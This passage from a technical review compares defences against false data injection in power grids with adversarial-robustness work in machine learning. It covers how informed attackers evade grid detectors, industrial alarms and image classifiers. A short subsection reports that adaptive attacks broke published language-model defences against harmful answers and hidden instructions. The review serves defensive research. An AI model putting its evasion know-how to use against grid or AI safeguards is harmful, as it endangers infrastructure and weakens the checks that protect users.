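The comparison favours padding because the attacker knew the detector's network and training data but not the padding, which was the most relevant information. The paper mentions an attack on randomized detectors by informed opponents but gives no separate results for it, and it leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

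Padding with realistic values worked about as well as padding with zeros, doing slightly better on two grids and slightly worse on the other two. Riya and colleagues argue that an attacker could exploit knowing that the padding is all zeros, which is plausible. But an attacker could also learn the distributions that the realistic values come from, and the paper reports no test of either case.

Riya and colleagues also offer an algebraic argument for padding. They treat the padding as extra columns of H and conclude that false data consistent with the original matrix will generally be inconsistent with the enlarged one. This is wrong, because extra columns can only add to the alterations that count as consistent, so every alteration of the form Hc remains consistent. The padding also affects only the detector's input, and the state estimator still uses the original H. The case for padding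 therefore rests on the simulations.

### Detectors based on the physics of the grid

Several papers from 2026 use grid physics to improve on purely statistical detectors. The loop detector of Li and colleagues, described earlier, checks whether the flows around each closed loop of lines satisfy the DC equations. On the same simulated attacks, a recurrent network reached an F1 score of at most 60.2 per cent, and an isolation forest, which looks for samples that are easy to separate from the rest, stayed below 18 per cent.

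A version of the detector that learned the equations from the readings alone, without knowing which lines form loops, scored 57 to 60 per cent on the 30-node grid, compared with 92 to 96 per cent for the loop detector. On the 118-node grid, the gap narrowed to between one and five percentage points. Knowing the layout helps because the detector can estimate each loop's equation separately, using readings from the few lines in that loop.

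Li and colleagues express this advantage as an expected squared error in the learned equation. For the whole network at once it is

σ²(1 + rank(H)/(T − n)),

where σ² is the noise variance, T is the number of past sets of readings and n, in this formula, counts all the nodes. With 200 sets of readings from the 118-node network, this is 2.4 times the noise variance. For a single loop of four lines, the corresponding error is only 1.5 per cent above the noise variance.

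None of the four attacks in these tests targeted the loop detector. All of them relied on a grid model learned from data, and the detector detects the errors in that model. The loop equations hold in every state of the grid, so false data that exactly match a possible state satisfy them too. An attacker who knows H can therefore evade the detector without knowing that it exists.

A second paper addresses small changes in the readings that cause large errors in the estimate. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, consider changes c in the state for which

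‖Hc‖ ≤ τ‖c‖,

where τ is a small tolerance. These are the poorly observable directions discussed earlier. For example, if a single line with a large constant connects part of the grid to the rest, the voltage angles beyond that line can shift a lot with little change in its flow. False data of this kind can be smaller than the ordinary noise.

The detector uses past readings to find directions in which they rarely vary much, and raises an alarm when new readings move in those directions. Much of the paper concerns data preparation. Researchers commonly rescale each meter's readings by their average and spread, but this distorts the geometric relations that physics imposes between meters. Li and colleagues prove that their preparation preserves the separation between changes that physics allows and those it rules out. On grids of 14 to 118 nodes, the detector outperformed an autoencoder, a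 recurrent network and two other learned detectors.

The attackers in this paper can change any reading and have a long record of normal data, which Li and colleagues describe as a worst case. But they are not assumed to know the detector. The detector also has the same limit as the loop equations. If it learned the physical directions perfectly, an alteration of the form Hc would have no component in the directions it monitors. It could then detect exactly consistent false data only by relying on the record, for instance if the grid has rarely moved in the direction the attacker chose.

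*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) looks for readings that lack the expected noise. Attackers can use a neural network to generate false readings, but a network trained to reproduce readings tends to smooth out their random errors, so the false readings may agree with one another too well. The usual residual test misses this because it raises an alarm only when the residual is too large. In the 300-node network, the chi-squared total averages 823 for genuine readings and falls below about 757 only 5 per cent of the time. A total of 400 would be strong evidence that something had removed the noise.

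An attacker who adds a consistent alteration to genuine readings leaves the original noise e in the data, so a check for missing noise would not reveal the attack. Attackers who generate readings can imitate the noise, as in the blind attack that Li and colleagues used to test their loop detector, which included artificial meter noise. A convincing test of a missing-noise detector would therefore have to include attackers who know that it checks for noise.

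## Defences and the evidence their designers offer

The detectors described so far are designed to recognize false readings after they arrive. Other defences work in advance by protecting enough meters from the attacker or by making the attacker's knowledge of the grid outdated. Some of these defences have counterparts in machine learning. In both fields, a guarantee depends on whether its assumptions about the attacker and the equipment hold.

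### Protecting a chosen set of meters

An attacker cannot make a consistent alteration if the meters outside their control determine the whole state. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) based a defence on this fact in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*. They showed that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect the attacks of the 2009 theorem. A basic set contains n meters, as many as there are state variables, from which an operator can calculate the whole state. With fewer than n protected meters, some nonzero c makes Hc zero at all of them, so an attacker could add Hc to the readings without altering any protected meter.

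At the three-meter junction, protecting any two meters is enough. In the 300-node network, the operator has to protect 299 of the 1,122 meters, or about 27 per cent. The choice of meters also matters. If the junction has a fourth meter, placed on the first line, protecting both meters on that line leaves the second line exposed, because those two meters measure the same flow.

A utility that cannot afford full protection may want to secure the most important parts of its grid first. Suzhi Bi and Ying Jun Zhang proved in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* that protected meters secure a group of state variables exactly when an operator could calculate those variables from the protected meters alone. Voltage angles are measured relative to a reference node, so securing the angle at a distant node takes a chain of trusted readings between the two. These chains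 overlap, so the number of meters needed grows more slowly than the number of angles secured. On a 57-node network, securing one randomly chosen angle took an average of 8.8 meters, securing nine took 25.4, and securing 49 took 51.8.

Finding the smallest set of meters to protect in order to defend part of the state is NP-hard, but Bi and Zhang's approximate method needed on average about one meter more than the minimum. For a 300-node network it took less than two seconds, compared with a projected five days or more for an exact method. Kim and Poor (2011), in *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids*, had already proposed fast greedy methods for choosing which meters to protect and where to place secure phasor measurement units.

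Counting meters can overstate how much protection a grid needs, since one device may protect all the readings that a substation sends. Dán and Sandberg (2010), in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, found that far fewer than n such devices can be enough. They proved that every substation needs either its own protection or a protected neighbour, because otherwise an attacker could falsify the angle there by changing only unprotected readings. Meeting this condition does not always stop every attack, so their algorithm starts with a smallest set that meets it and adds protection where hidden attacks remain. For smaller budgets, they proposed placing devices to increase the number of meters or substations an attacker must compromise, either for the easiest target or on average.

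Some protection schemes have a narrower aim. *Protection Against Graph-Based False Data Injection Attacks on Power Systems* (2023) selects meters to counter "smooth" attacks, whose false angles change gradually from one node to the next. It leaves the best protection against a wide range of smooth attacks to future research.

All these guarantees require the protected readings to be genuine. In *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015) criticized earlier studies for assuming that a utility can protect some meters absolutely. In their model, whether an attacker can compromise a meter depends on how much the defender spends on it.

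Authentication proves that data came from a particular meter and did not change on the way to the control centre. Someone who tampers with the meter itself can still send correctly authenticated false data.

A phasor measurement unit can check a voltage angle independently of the other meters, but only if its clock is accurate. In a 60-hertz grid, a clock error of 46 microseconds shifts the measured angle by one degree. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) describes an experiment in which counterfeit GPS signals altered a unit's time stamps. A timing error of microseconds was enough to exceed the phase error that the applicable standards allow. Encrypting the unit's output would not prevent this, because the time stamps are already wrong before they are encrypted.

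### Trusted inputs for a classifier

Meter protection works because the measurement model shows which readings determine the rest. A classifier that used only protected pixels would be just as safe from changes to the other pixels, but nobody can calculate in advance which pixels it would need to stay accurate.

A camera could sign each picture to prove that nobody altered it. This would stop an attacker who changes pixels between the camera and the classifier, but not one who puts a printed patch in front of the lens. For spam, malware and online advertisements, the attacker writes the whole input, so a signature would only confirm who sent it. Learned detectors in power grids are easier to defend because their inputs come from meters that a utility can protect.

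### Changing the grid to outdate the attacker's model

The attacker in Liu and colleagues' study has to know the grid's current configuration. Moving target defence changes that configuration by altering the reactance of some lines (the line constant in the DC model). Operators can do this with D-FACTS devices, which attach to the line and were designed to control power flows. False data that match the old matrix H may then be inconsistent with the new one, H′.

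Bi and Zhang (2014) proposed keeping exact reactances secret as an alternative to securing meters. Adjustable devices remove the main weakness of this approach because they let a utility change the reactances after a leak.

An alteration Hc based on the old model H stays hidden if it also equals H′c′ for some c′, where H′ is the new model. Every alteration based on the old model becomes inconsistent with the new one exactly when the columns of the combined matrix [H H′] are linearly independent, which gives it rank 2n. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids*, call a defence that meets this condition complete. They report that a complete defence requires at least twice as many lines as state variables, and that most practical grids have too few.

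This is because new reactances change the equations for flows around closed loops, but not the rule that flows must add up at each node. The three-meter junction has no loops, so new reactances would not reveal any false data there. Each independent loop provides one new equation, which can rule out at most one of the n independent stale alterations. The table applies this count to four test networks from earlier sections, assuming that operators can adjust every line.

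| Network | State variables | Lines | Independent loops | Independent stale alterations that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 13 | 20 | 7 | At least 6 |
| 118 nodes | 117 | 186 | 69 | At least 48 |
| 300 nodes | 299 | 411 | 112 | At least 187 |
| 2,000 nodes (synthetic Texas) | 1,999 | 3,210 | 1,211 | At least 788 |

Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, demonstrated the problem on a network of four nodes joined in a single loop. They changed the reactance of one line at a time by 20 per cent and tested each change against two attacks computed before the change. Every change revealed one attack and left the residual of the other at exactly zero.

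They also proved that the defence works best if every alteration consistent with the old model is perpendicular to every alteration consistent with the new one. This is stricter than the rank condition, although the 2024 survey treats the two as equivalent. Two lines that cross at 10 degrees share only one point but are far from perpendicular. A stale alteration at 10 degrees to the new consistent set leaves only 17 per cent of its length in the residual, which meter noise may hide, so a complete defence can still miss many attacks.

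Real devices can rarely produce right angles, so Lakshminarayana and Yau proposed making the smallest angle between the two sets as large as the budget allows. They conjectured that a larger angle would reveal more attacks. In simulations on the 14-node network, with adjustable devices on six lines, detection improved as the angle rose towards 0.45 radians.

These simulations have two weaknesses. Under the paper's definition, the smallest angle is zero whenever the two sets share a direction. They always share one in this network, so the reported angles must measure separation in some other way. The simulation also drew 1,000 attacks at random, and random attacks almost never fall exactly in the hidden directions. An attacker who does not know the new reactances may also struggle to find those directions, but a test of the worst case would have to include them.

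### What moving the target costs

Operators normally choose reactances that keep generation costs low, so deliberately changing them usually raises those costs. In the four-node example, the increases calculated from the generators' outputs range from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. Lakshminarayana and Yau compare the extra cost to an insurance premium, which the operator pays whether or not an attack occurs. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) likewise reports that changes that make attacks easier to detect generally cost more.

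*Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) reviews more encouraging figures for the 14-node network. In one study, adjusting the reactances of five lines by up to 20 per cent reduced power losses from 3.51 to 3.35 megawatts, but the original reactances had not been set to reduce losses, which left room for savings. Another study found nearly 10,000 combinations of changes that kept losses within 1 per cent. Neither figure measures how many attacks these low-loss changes would reveal.

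The 2025 paper omits the price of the devices because it assumes they are already in place. A utility without them would have to buy and install them, and the 2024 survey includes that cost.

The defence also depends on how quickly an attacker can learn the new model from intercepted readings. Lakshminarayana and Yau cite an earlier study which found that an attacker needs about 500 to 1,000 sets of readings to pass the residual test on the 14-node network. Assuming 5 to 10 seconds between sets, they estimated that learning would take a few hours and suggested changing reactances every hour. But 500 sets at five-second intervals take only about 42 minutes. The more recent blind attacks described above also passed the test with short records, so an hour may be too long. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) assumes that changes come faster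 than the attacker can learn.

An operator can save money by changing the lines only after a learned detector raises an alarm. Genuine readings will satisfy the new equations, whereas stale false data may contradict them. According to the survey, this greatly reduces false alarms and the number of changes, but it works only if the detector flags the attack first. Other designs hide the change from the attacker by keeping power flows the same, which weakens detection.

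### Secret signals in the controls

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a different use of secrecy, now known as physical watermarking, to expose replay attacks. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. Replayed readings don't, because they were recorded in response to an earlier signal.

Suppose the controller varies a generator's output by a secret random amount with a standard deviation of 2, and the meter's error has the same standard deviation. The gap between a genuine reading and the expected output has a variance of 4. If an attacker replays a recording, the old and new signals each add 4, so the variance is 12. By the divergence formula used earlier for scaled residuals, each reading contributes 0.45 to the evidence of an attack. If the secret signal has a standard deviation of only 0.5, each reading contributes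 0.0036, so detection takes about 125 times as many readings. The smaller signal's variance is one sixteenth as large, so it disturbs the generator less.

Watermarking relies on the attacker being unable to predict the signal or reproduce its effect on the readings. It does little against the attack in the 2009 theorem, which adds a consistent alteration to genuine readings and so leaves their response to the signal intact. Test signals also fail to improve detection in linear systems when the attacker knows the model.

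Yu, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *An Integrated Detection System Against False Data Injection Attacks*, watermarked the measurement data instead of the controls. They combined the watermark with an anomaly detector to catch both subtle and large alterations, and reported detecting both accurately in their experiments. Like authentication, such a watermark helps only if the attacker cannot preserve or forge it.

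### Randomized and changing classifiers

Several defences for image classifiers are also designed to make an attacker's knowledge outdated. According to Lakshminarayana and colleagues' survey, fMTD makes randomly altered copies of a network, combines their votes on the label and replaces the copies from time to time. MTDeep uses networks with different designs. Morphence trains its networks on differently transformed data and on adversarial examples, then uses the most confident answer. Running and retraining multiple networks takes more computing power and memory, and may increase errors on genuine inputs.

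Changing a power line alters the physical process that produces the readings. Genuine readings then follow the new equations, so the operator can test for false data built to fit the old ones. Replacing a classifier leaves both genuine and altered images unchanged, so that defence works only if an image that fools one network usually fails to fool the next. The grid defence, by contrast, has an exact condition for success, even if few grids meet it.

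### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training does not depend on keeping anything secret. Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2018, as a problem of minimizing the worst loss:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ].

Here w stands for the network's parameters, x is a training image with label y, δ is the alteration to the image, L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and E is the average over the training data. At each step, the program searches for the alteration to each image that most increases the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. The search makes training several times slower.

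The method has no guarantee, because the inner search may miss the worst alteration. The evidence for it comes from attacking the trained network. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 grey levels out of 255 per pixel value, Madry and colleagues' network correctly classified about 46 per cent of altered images and 87 per cent of unaltered ones. In 2024, a method called MeanSparse set a record of 75.3 per cent under the same limit against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Much of the progress in between came from larger networks and more training data.

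### Certificates for predictions

A certificate is a proof that no alteration within the budget can change the answer, including by attacks that nobody has invented yet. The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. It classifies many copies of an input, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most frequent label. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, give the certified distance as

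(v/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where v is the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely label and the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations.

With a noise level of 0.5 and probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent for the first and second labels, the certified ℓ₂ distance is 0.64. An alteration of that length shifts the cloud of noisy copies by 1.28 standard deviations. In the worst case, this brings both probabilities to 50 per cent, so any smaller alteration leaves the first label ahead. Unlike a defence that hides its random choices, this one keeps its guarantee even if the attacker knows the whole method.

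The classifier has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence but not certainty. Computing the certificate also takes thousands of runs of the network for each image. More noise can extend the certified distance, but it makes the images harder to recognize.

Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within an ℓ₂ distance of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. By 2022, Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71 per cent by removing noise from each copy before classifying it. The certified changes are still tiny. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input, a distance of 0.5 changes each value by about a third of a grey level.

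Certified accuracy is usually lower than accuracy against known attacks. On CIFAR-10, the certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 33 per cent at 8 grey levels, compared with 75.3 per cent for MeanSparse. These are different networks, so the gap does not measure how many successful attacks remain undiscovered. For any one network, the true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

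### Error bounds for state estimates

A linear state estimator has a certificate for small changes without any smoothing, but the error bound of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, is better suited to attacks that make large changes to the readings of a few meters. It also limits how far the estimate can be from the true state, whereas a classifier's certificate guarantees only that the label, which may already be wrong, will stay the same.

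The bound depends on enough untampered readings contradicting the false ones, which engineers can in principle check from H. Certificates for images depend on a limit on the size of the changes, and no calculation can show that a real attacker will stay within it.

### Carrying a certificate through to a controller

Some wrong predictions are more harmful than others. If a car's camera system mistakes a sunny day for a rainy one, the car may drive too cautiously, but the opposite mistake could make it skid. Yang and colleagues therefore define a set of safe answers for each correct label. Their certificate guarantees only that the answer stays within this set, so it can cover larger alterations to the input than one that guarantees the answer won't change at all.

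Researchers applied randomised smoothing to a simulated car that estimates the tyres' grip on the road from camera images and uses the estimate to stay in its lane. The smoothed predictor returns the median estimate over many noisy copies of the image. If an alteration to the image is no larger than the standard deviation of the noise, the median for the altered image lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the estimates for noisy copies of the original. The controller receives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate, and its design keeps the car stable for every value in that range.

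The guarantee assumes that the error on unaltered images has a known limit, β, and that the true grip lies in the range. A certificate against alterations cannot establish β, which has to come from testing or some other argument. The printed theorem also calculates the range from the unaltered image, which the car does not have during an attack. A range based on the altered image would have to be somewhat wider.

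Yang and colleagues prove their result for alterations of any size, as long as the range is wide enough to cover them. A wider range makes the controller more cautious, and in an extreme case the car may have to stop. The guarantee therefore covers stability, but not whether the car reaches its destination.

N-1 reliability gives power grids a similar margin, but the Texas simulations did not establish how large a state-estimation error that margin can absorb.

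## Defences tested again by attackers who know them

Most of the evidence for the defences described so far comes from the people who designed them. In machine learning, others have retested many published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. One successful attack within the stated threat model refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack may only mean that the tester did not search well enough.

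### Three rounds of tests

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested all ten detection methods from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. It tested all nine that claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no proof. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reported results for all thirteen defences it chose from ICLR and two similar conferences, each illustrating a different idea.

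| Test | Defences | Result against an attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors | All evaded: five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 defences | Six broken completely and one partly; two performed as claimed |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defences | All weaker than claimed, and most no better than an undefended classifier |

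The two defences that performed as claimed both used adversarial training. One of them was the network of Madry and colleagues.

In total, informed attackers broke or weakened 30 of the 32 defences. This is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general, because the 2020 group chose its defences for variety and Carlini took part in all three studies. All three groups published their code, which makes the results easy to check. The designers of 12 of the 13 defences tested in 2020 confirmed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

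How much the attacker knows can change a result completely. One of the ten detectors from 2017 added an output class for altered images. It caught 98.5 per cent of altered digits when the attacker did not know about it, but every attack succeeded when the attacker did, with changes only about 10 per cent larger on average.

The most resistant detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off, and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. The detector still caught 60 per cent of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On small colour pictures the attack needed changes about five times as large as before, but people still could not see them. If the researchers had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

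### Errors that recurred

In 2017, hardly any designers tested their defences against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, about a third did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The thirteen defences failed anyway, so the main problem had become the quality of those tests.

Most attack programs use the gradient of the classifier's score to decide how to change an image. Some defences make the gradient useless, for instance by rounding the input or adding randomness, so the program finds no adversarial examples even though they still exist. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients and found that seven of the nine defences from 2018 owed their apparent robustness to it.

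One of the seven defences resized each image at random and padded it randomly with zeros, much like the random padding that Li and colleagues later proposed for grid detectors. When the designers of the image defence tested it, their strongest attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8 per cent. The designers had dismissed a stronger attack, covering many more random arrangements, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues' attack accounted for the randomness and reduced accuracy to zero.

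Designers sometimes missed signs in their own published results that their test attacks were too weak. One defence combined adversarial training with a recoding of each picture's colours. Its designers reported 80 per cent accuracy against white-box attacks, but only 67 per cent on altered images made for a different network. An attacker with less information should not do better, so the white-box attack must have been weak. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30 per cent. Adversarial training alone kept it at about 50 per cent, so the recoding had made the classifier less robust.

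By 2020 the errors were subtler. Some designers reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Others gave the simulated attacker a goal that did not quite match what counted as success. For example, one defence had a separate detector for each class of image, and its designers' attack tried to fool several detectors when fooling one would have been enough. Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected this defence to hold. With a more precise goal, they reduced its robust accuracy from 30 to 11 per cent in one version and from 55 to 37 per cent in another, both at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

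Changing a standard attack can also weaken a test. Another detector used a version of an attack that lacked one of the usual steps, and its designers tested it with the same version. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without setting off any alarms.

### Norms and public benchmarks

The three papers similarly recommend that designers state exactly what the attacker knows and can change, make a claim that others can test, and try to break the defence with an attack made for it. Athalye and colleagues add that a threat model should not artificially limit the attacker's computing time, since a defence that only slows an attack from one second to ten is no more robust.

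Carlini and Wagner asked detector designers to report false alarms as well as detections, and suggested giving the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They also warned against testing only on handwritten digits. Designers had proposed two of the ten detectors for digits alone. On colour pictures, these two caught 70 per cent of attacks only by also rejecting 40 per cent of genuine images. A third detector, which worked fairly well on digits, rated altered colour pictures as more natural than the originals 80 per cent of the time.

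Retesting a defence is much easier when its code is available. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors they tested in 2017, even after contacting the designers. By 2020, the code for all thirteen defences was either public or provided on request.

Public rankings such as RobustBench apply the same attacks to every defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that these rankings also excluded defences that are hard to evaluate, such as those that rely on randomness. Excluding them makes the scores more trustworthy but limits the kinds of defence covered.

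A standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack cannot replace an adaptive test. Its designers had tried it on four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined. It succeeded only partly against two of them, both of which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

### Whether large language models are harder to test

Attackers try to make large language models give harmful answers or follow instructions hidden in a document. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) warned early on that research on these models might repeat the mistakes made in testing image defences.

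Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that evaluation had become harder. Testing an image classifier only requires checking whether the label is wrong, while testing a language model requires judging whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often leave this judgement to another language model, which may be open to attack itself. Attackers also face no natural limit on what they may write. Companies change their models without announcing it, so a later test may not examine the same system.

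Rando and colleagues also discussed opposing views. One is that the work looks harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real attackers. Another is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. They replied to the second view that this may be progress against typical attacks, but that the worst case has barely improved.

*Adversarial Alignment* counted more than 50 defences from leading conferences that later adaptive attacks had bypassed, but predicted that outsiders would rarely test language-model defences with such attacks, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks inefficient. Later the same year, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tested twelve language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried, whereas a fixed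 set of attacks succeeded in none. The prediction was therefore too pessimistic about whether such tests would happen, but it may still be right that few outsiders have the means to run them, since Nasr and colleagues say that a proper test requires considerable resources.

Other papers accept that defences should be tested by attackers who know them, but don't fully meet that standard. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) leaves such tests to future research. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) accepts that a low success rate for fixed attacks shows little until an independent attacker has adapted to the defence. Its adaptive test used a different model as the attacker, but the defence's designers ran the test themselves, on 30 scenarios.

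### The damage an undetected attacker can do

An attacker who falsifies a sensor can usually choose how far to distort it. A small enough distortion escapes any detector that tolerates noise, so what matters is how much damage an undetected distortion can do. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compares detectors by this measure.

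Urbina and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model of the physical process, the alarm test and its threshold, and always stays just below the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker makes the distortion smaller. Every detector then has a detection rate of zero, so that rate cannot be used to compare detectors. The researchers instead measured how far the attacker could push an important quantity per unit of time, and compared this with the average time between false alarms. They preferred that average to a false-alarm rate because a rate of 0.1 per cent means little without knowing how often the detector makes a decision.

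Urbina and colleagues showed why a new measure was needed with an experiment in a room-sized water-treatment plant. Their first detector, built from a simple linear model, caught every attack they tried on the acidity sensor. They then designed attacks to stay below the detection threshold. Against a linear model, such an attack could bring the water below pH 5, acidic enough to damage filters and pipes, in less than three minutes. Against the most detailed nonlinear model they tried, the attack would have taken more than five minutes.

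They also compared two kinds of alarm. The usual residual test judges each moment separately, so an attacker can keep the residual just below the threshold indefinitely. A cumulative test adds up small deviations:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − b).

Here rₖ is the residual at step k, and b is an allowance that keeps S near zero in normal operation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold. Once an attacker has raised S to that threshold, they can sustain a residual of only b at each step without setting off the alarm.

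In one experiment, the attacker falsified the water level in a tank, which would overflow if the true level was 0.3 metres higher than the reported one. The cumulative test prevented an overflow at a setting that gave a false alarm about every 170 minutes. The ordinary test could prevent one only with a threshold so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative test also did better on recordings from a large American water utility and in simulations of power-grid frequency control. Yet about three quarters of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues reviewed, including the 2009 work on false data injection, judged each moment separately.

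Recordings from a working utility give realistic false alarms, but researchers cannot attack the utility. Simulations allow any attack, but their false alarms are less realistic. A test plant allows attacks that do not endanger people or equipment.

The damage also depended on the controller's design. In the grid simulation, an attacker who manipulated the equipment that adjusts generation could keep the frequency away from 60 hertz under a simple controller. A controller that also responded to accumulated past errors brought the frequency back. It did not protect against a falsified sensor, because it then corrected towards a false value.

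Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls all sensors and actuators can do unlimited damage without changing the residual. By the 2009 theorem, an attacker who controls the right meters can likewise add unlimited error to a linear grid estimate without changing the residual. All residual tests therefore do equally badly against such an attacker when judged by how much error can go undetected.

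*Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) later used a similar standard. It describes a system that calculates whether a hidden attacker could bring a plant into an unsafe state before the alarm goes off, and warns the operators if so.

### Repeated tests of industrial detectors

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) provide the closest parallel to the tests of image defences in *No Need to Know Physics*. They tested four detectors from leading security conferences, all of which learn a plant's normal behaviour from data rather than from physical equations. Three failed against simple patterns of false readings. Even a constant value could reduce the detection rate to zero, although a person watching the display would have noticed it.

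Genuine readings agree across sensors, change at plausible speeds and contain a typical amount of noise. The designers expected their detectors to learn these regularities, but three of the four did not do so reliably. Erba and Tippenhauer attribute the fourth detector's success to the properties it checked. Their attacker did not need a physical model of the plant and used general patterns of false readings that were not tailored to each detector. The three failures are therefore strong evidence against those detectors, but the fourth might still fail against an attack designed for it.

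An earlier study, *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019), simulated an attacker who knew the detector completely. In data from a water-distribution test plant, falsifying only four of the 82 sensors reduced the share of attack readings that the detector flagged from 68 to 12 per cent. In a live trial at the plant, the detector caught four of five physical manipulations when nobody tried to hide them, but none when the simulated attacker, who could change every reading, also falsified the sensor data.

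The success of replay attacks depended heavily on how many sensors the attacker could access. In a simulated network with 43 sensors, replaying old readings from all of them hid the attack completely. When the attacker could replay fewer than 40, the detector flagged more of the attack than it did with no concealment, because the old readings contradicted the current ones. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reports that Zizzo and colleagues studied the water-treatment plant that Urbina and colleagues had used, and found that attackers could hide real attacks there by falsifying an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors.

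### How often grid defences face an adaptive attacker

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many papers on grid defences test an adaptive attacker. Urbina and colleagues came closest with their review of about 45 earlier studies, many of them on power grids. Fewer than half measured the effects of an attack, about a quarter reported a detection rate, and a fifth reported a false-alarm rate. Urbina and colleagues did not report how many attackers adapted to the detector, but they found no consistent model of the attacker.

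Earlier sections described several grid defences. Li and colleagues attacked their own retrained detector directly, but the papers on random padding, the loop detector and Lakshminarayana and Yau's moving target defence report no results for attacks tailored to the defence. In each case the designers ran the tests themselves. These examples are too few to show how common adaptive tests are, but they include no retests by outsiders like those of Carlini and Wagner.

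### Three measures of a detector

Changing the measure used to compare detectors can reverse their ranking. In a hypothetical example, three detectors monitor the flow on a power line, and each raises one false alarm a week. Detector A is a neural network trained on simulated attacks. Detector B is the same network after adversarial training. Detector C raises an alarm whenever the estimated flow differs from a trusted forecast by more than 10 megawatts.

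The first measure is the share of 100 stored attacks that each detector catches. The second is its robust accuracy on the same attacks when an attacker who knows the detector may change each reading by up to a further 2 megawatts. The third is the largest difference from the forecast that an attacker can create without triggering an alarm.

| Detector | Stored attacks caught | Robust accuracy | Largest undetected difference |
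|---|---|---|---|
| A: neural network | 99% | 20% | 60 MW |
| B: with adversarial training | 90% | 85% | 40 MW |
| C: forecast limit | 70% | 65% | 10 MW |

Detector A ranks first by detection rate and last by the other two measures. It misses one stored attack in 100, but an informed attacker can look for more like it. Detector C misses 30 stored attacks, all of which keep the estimate within 10 megawatts of the forecast. Detector B is the most robust to small changes but misses some large ones, as did Li and colleagues' retrained grid detector.

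The detection rate is informative if the stored attacks resemble those a utility will face and the attackers do not know about the detector. Robust accuracy is more useful against informed attackers, provided that the budget matches what they can change. The largest undetected difference needs no such budget, but it depends on which meters the attacker controls. Someone also has to decide which quantity matters. An error of 40 megawatts may be harmless on a lightly loaded line, while an error of 10 may be serious on a line near its limit. The Texas simulations examined such physical effects, but their attacker only had to pass the residual test, not a learned detector.

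The last two measures also depend on how well the tester searched for attacks, unless a proof covers every possible attack. A better attack can lower the robust accuracy or raise the undetected difference, as Carlini and Wagner's second attempt did after their first largely failed.

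## Tests on working systems and records of real incidents

Most of the results so far come from equations or researchers' own simulations. Commercial control-room software has settings and safeguards that simplified models lack, and real attackers may want something other than a wrong estimate.

### False data in control-room software

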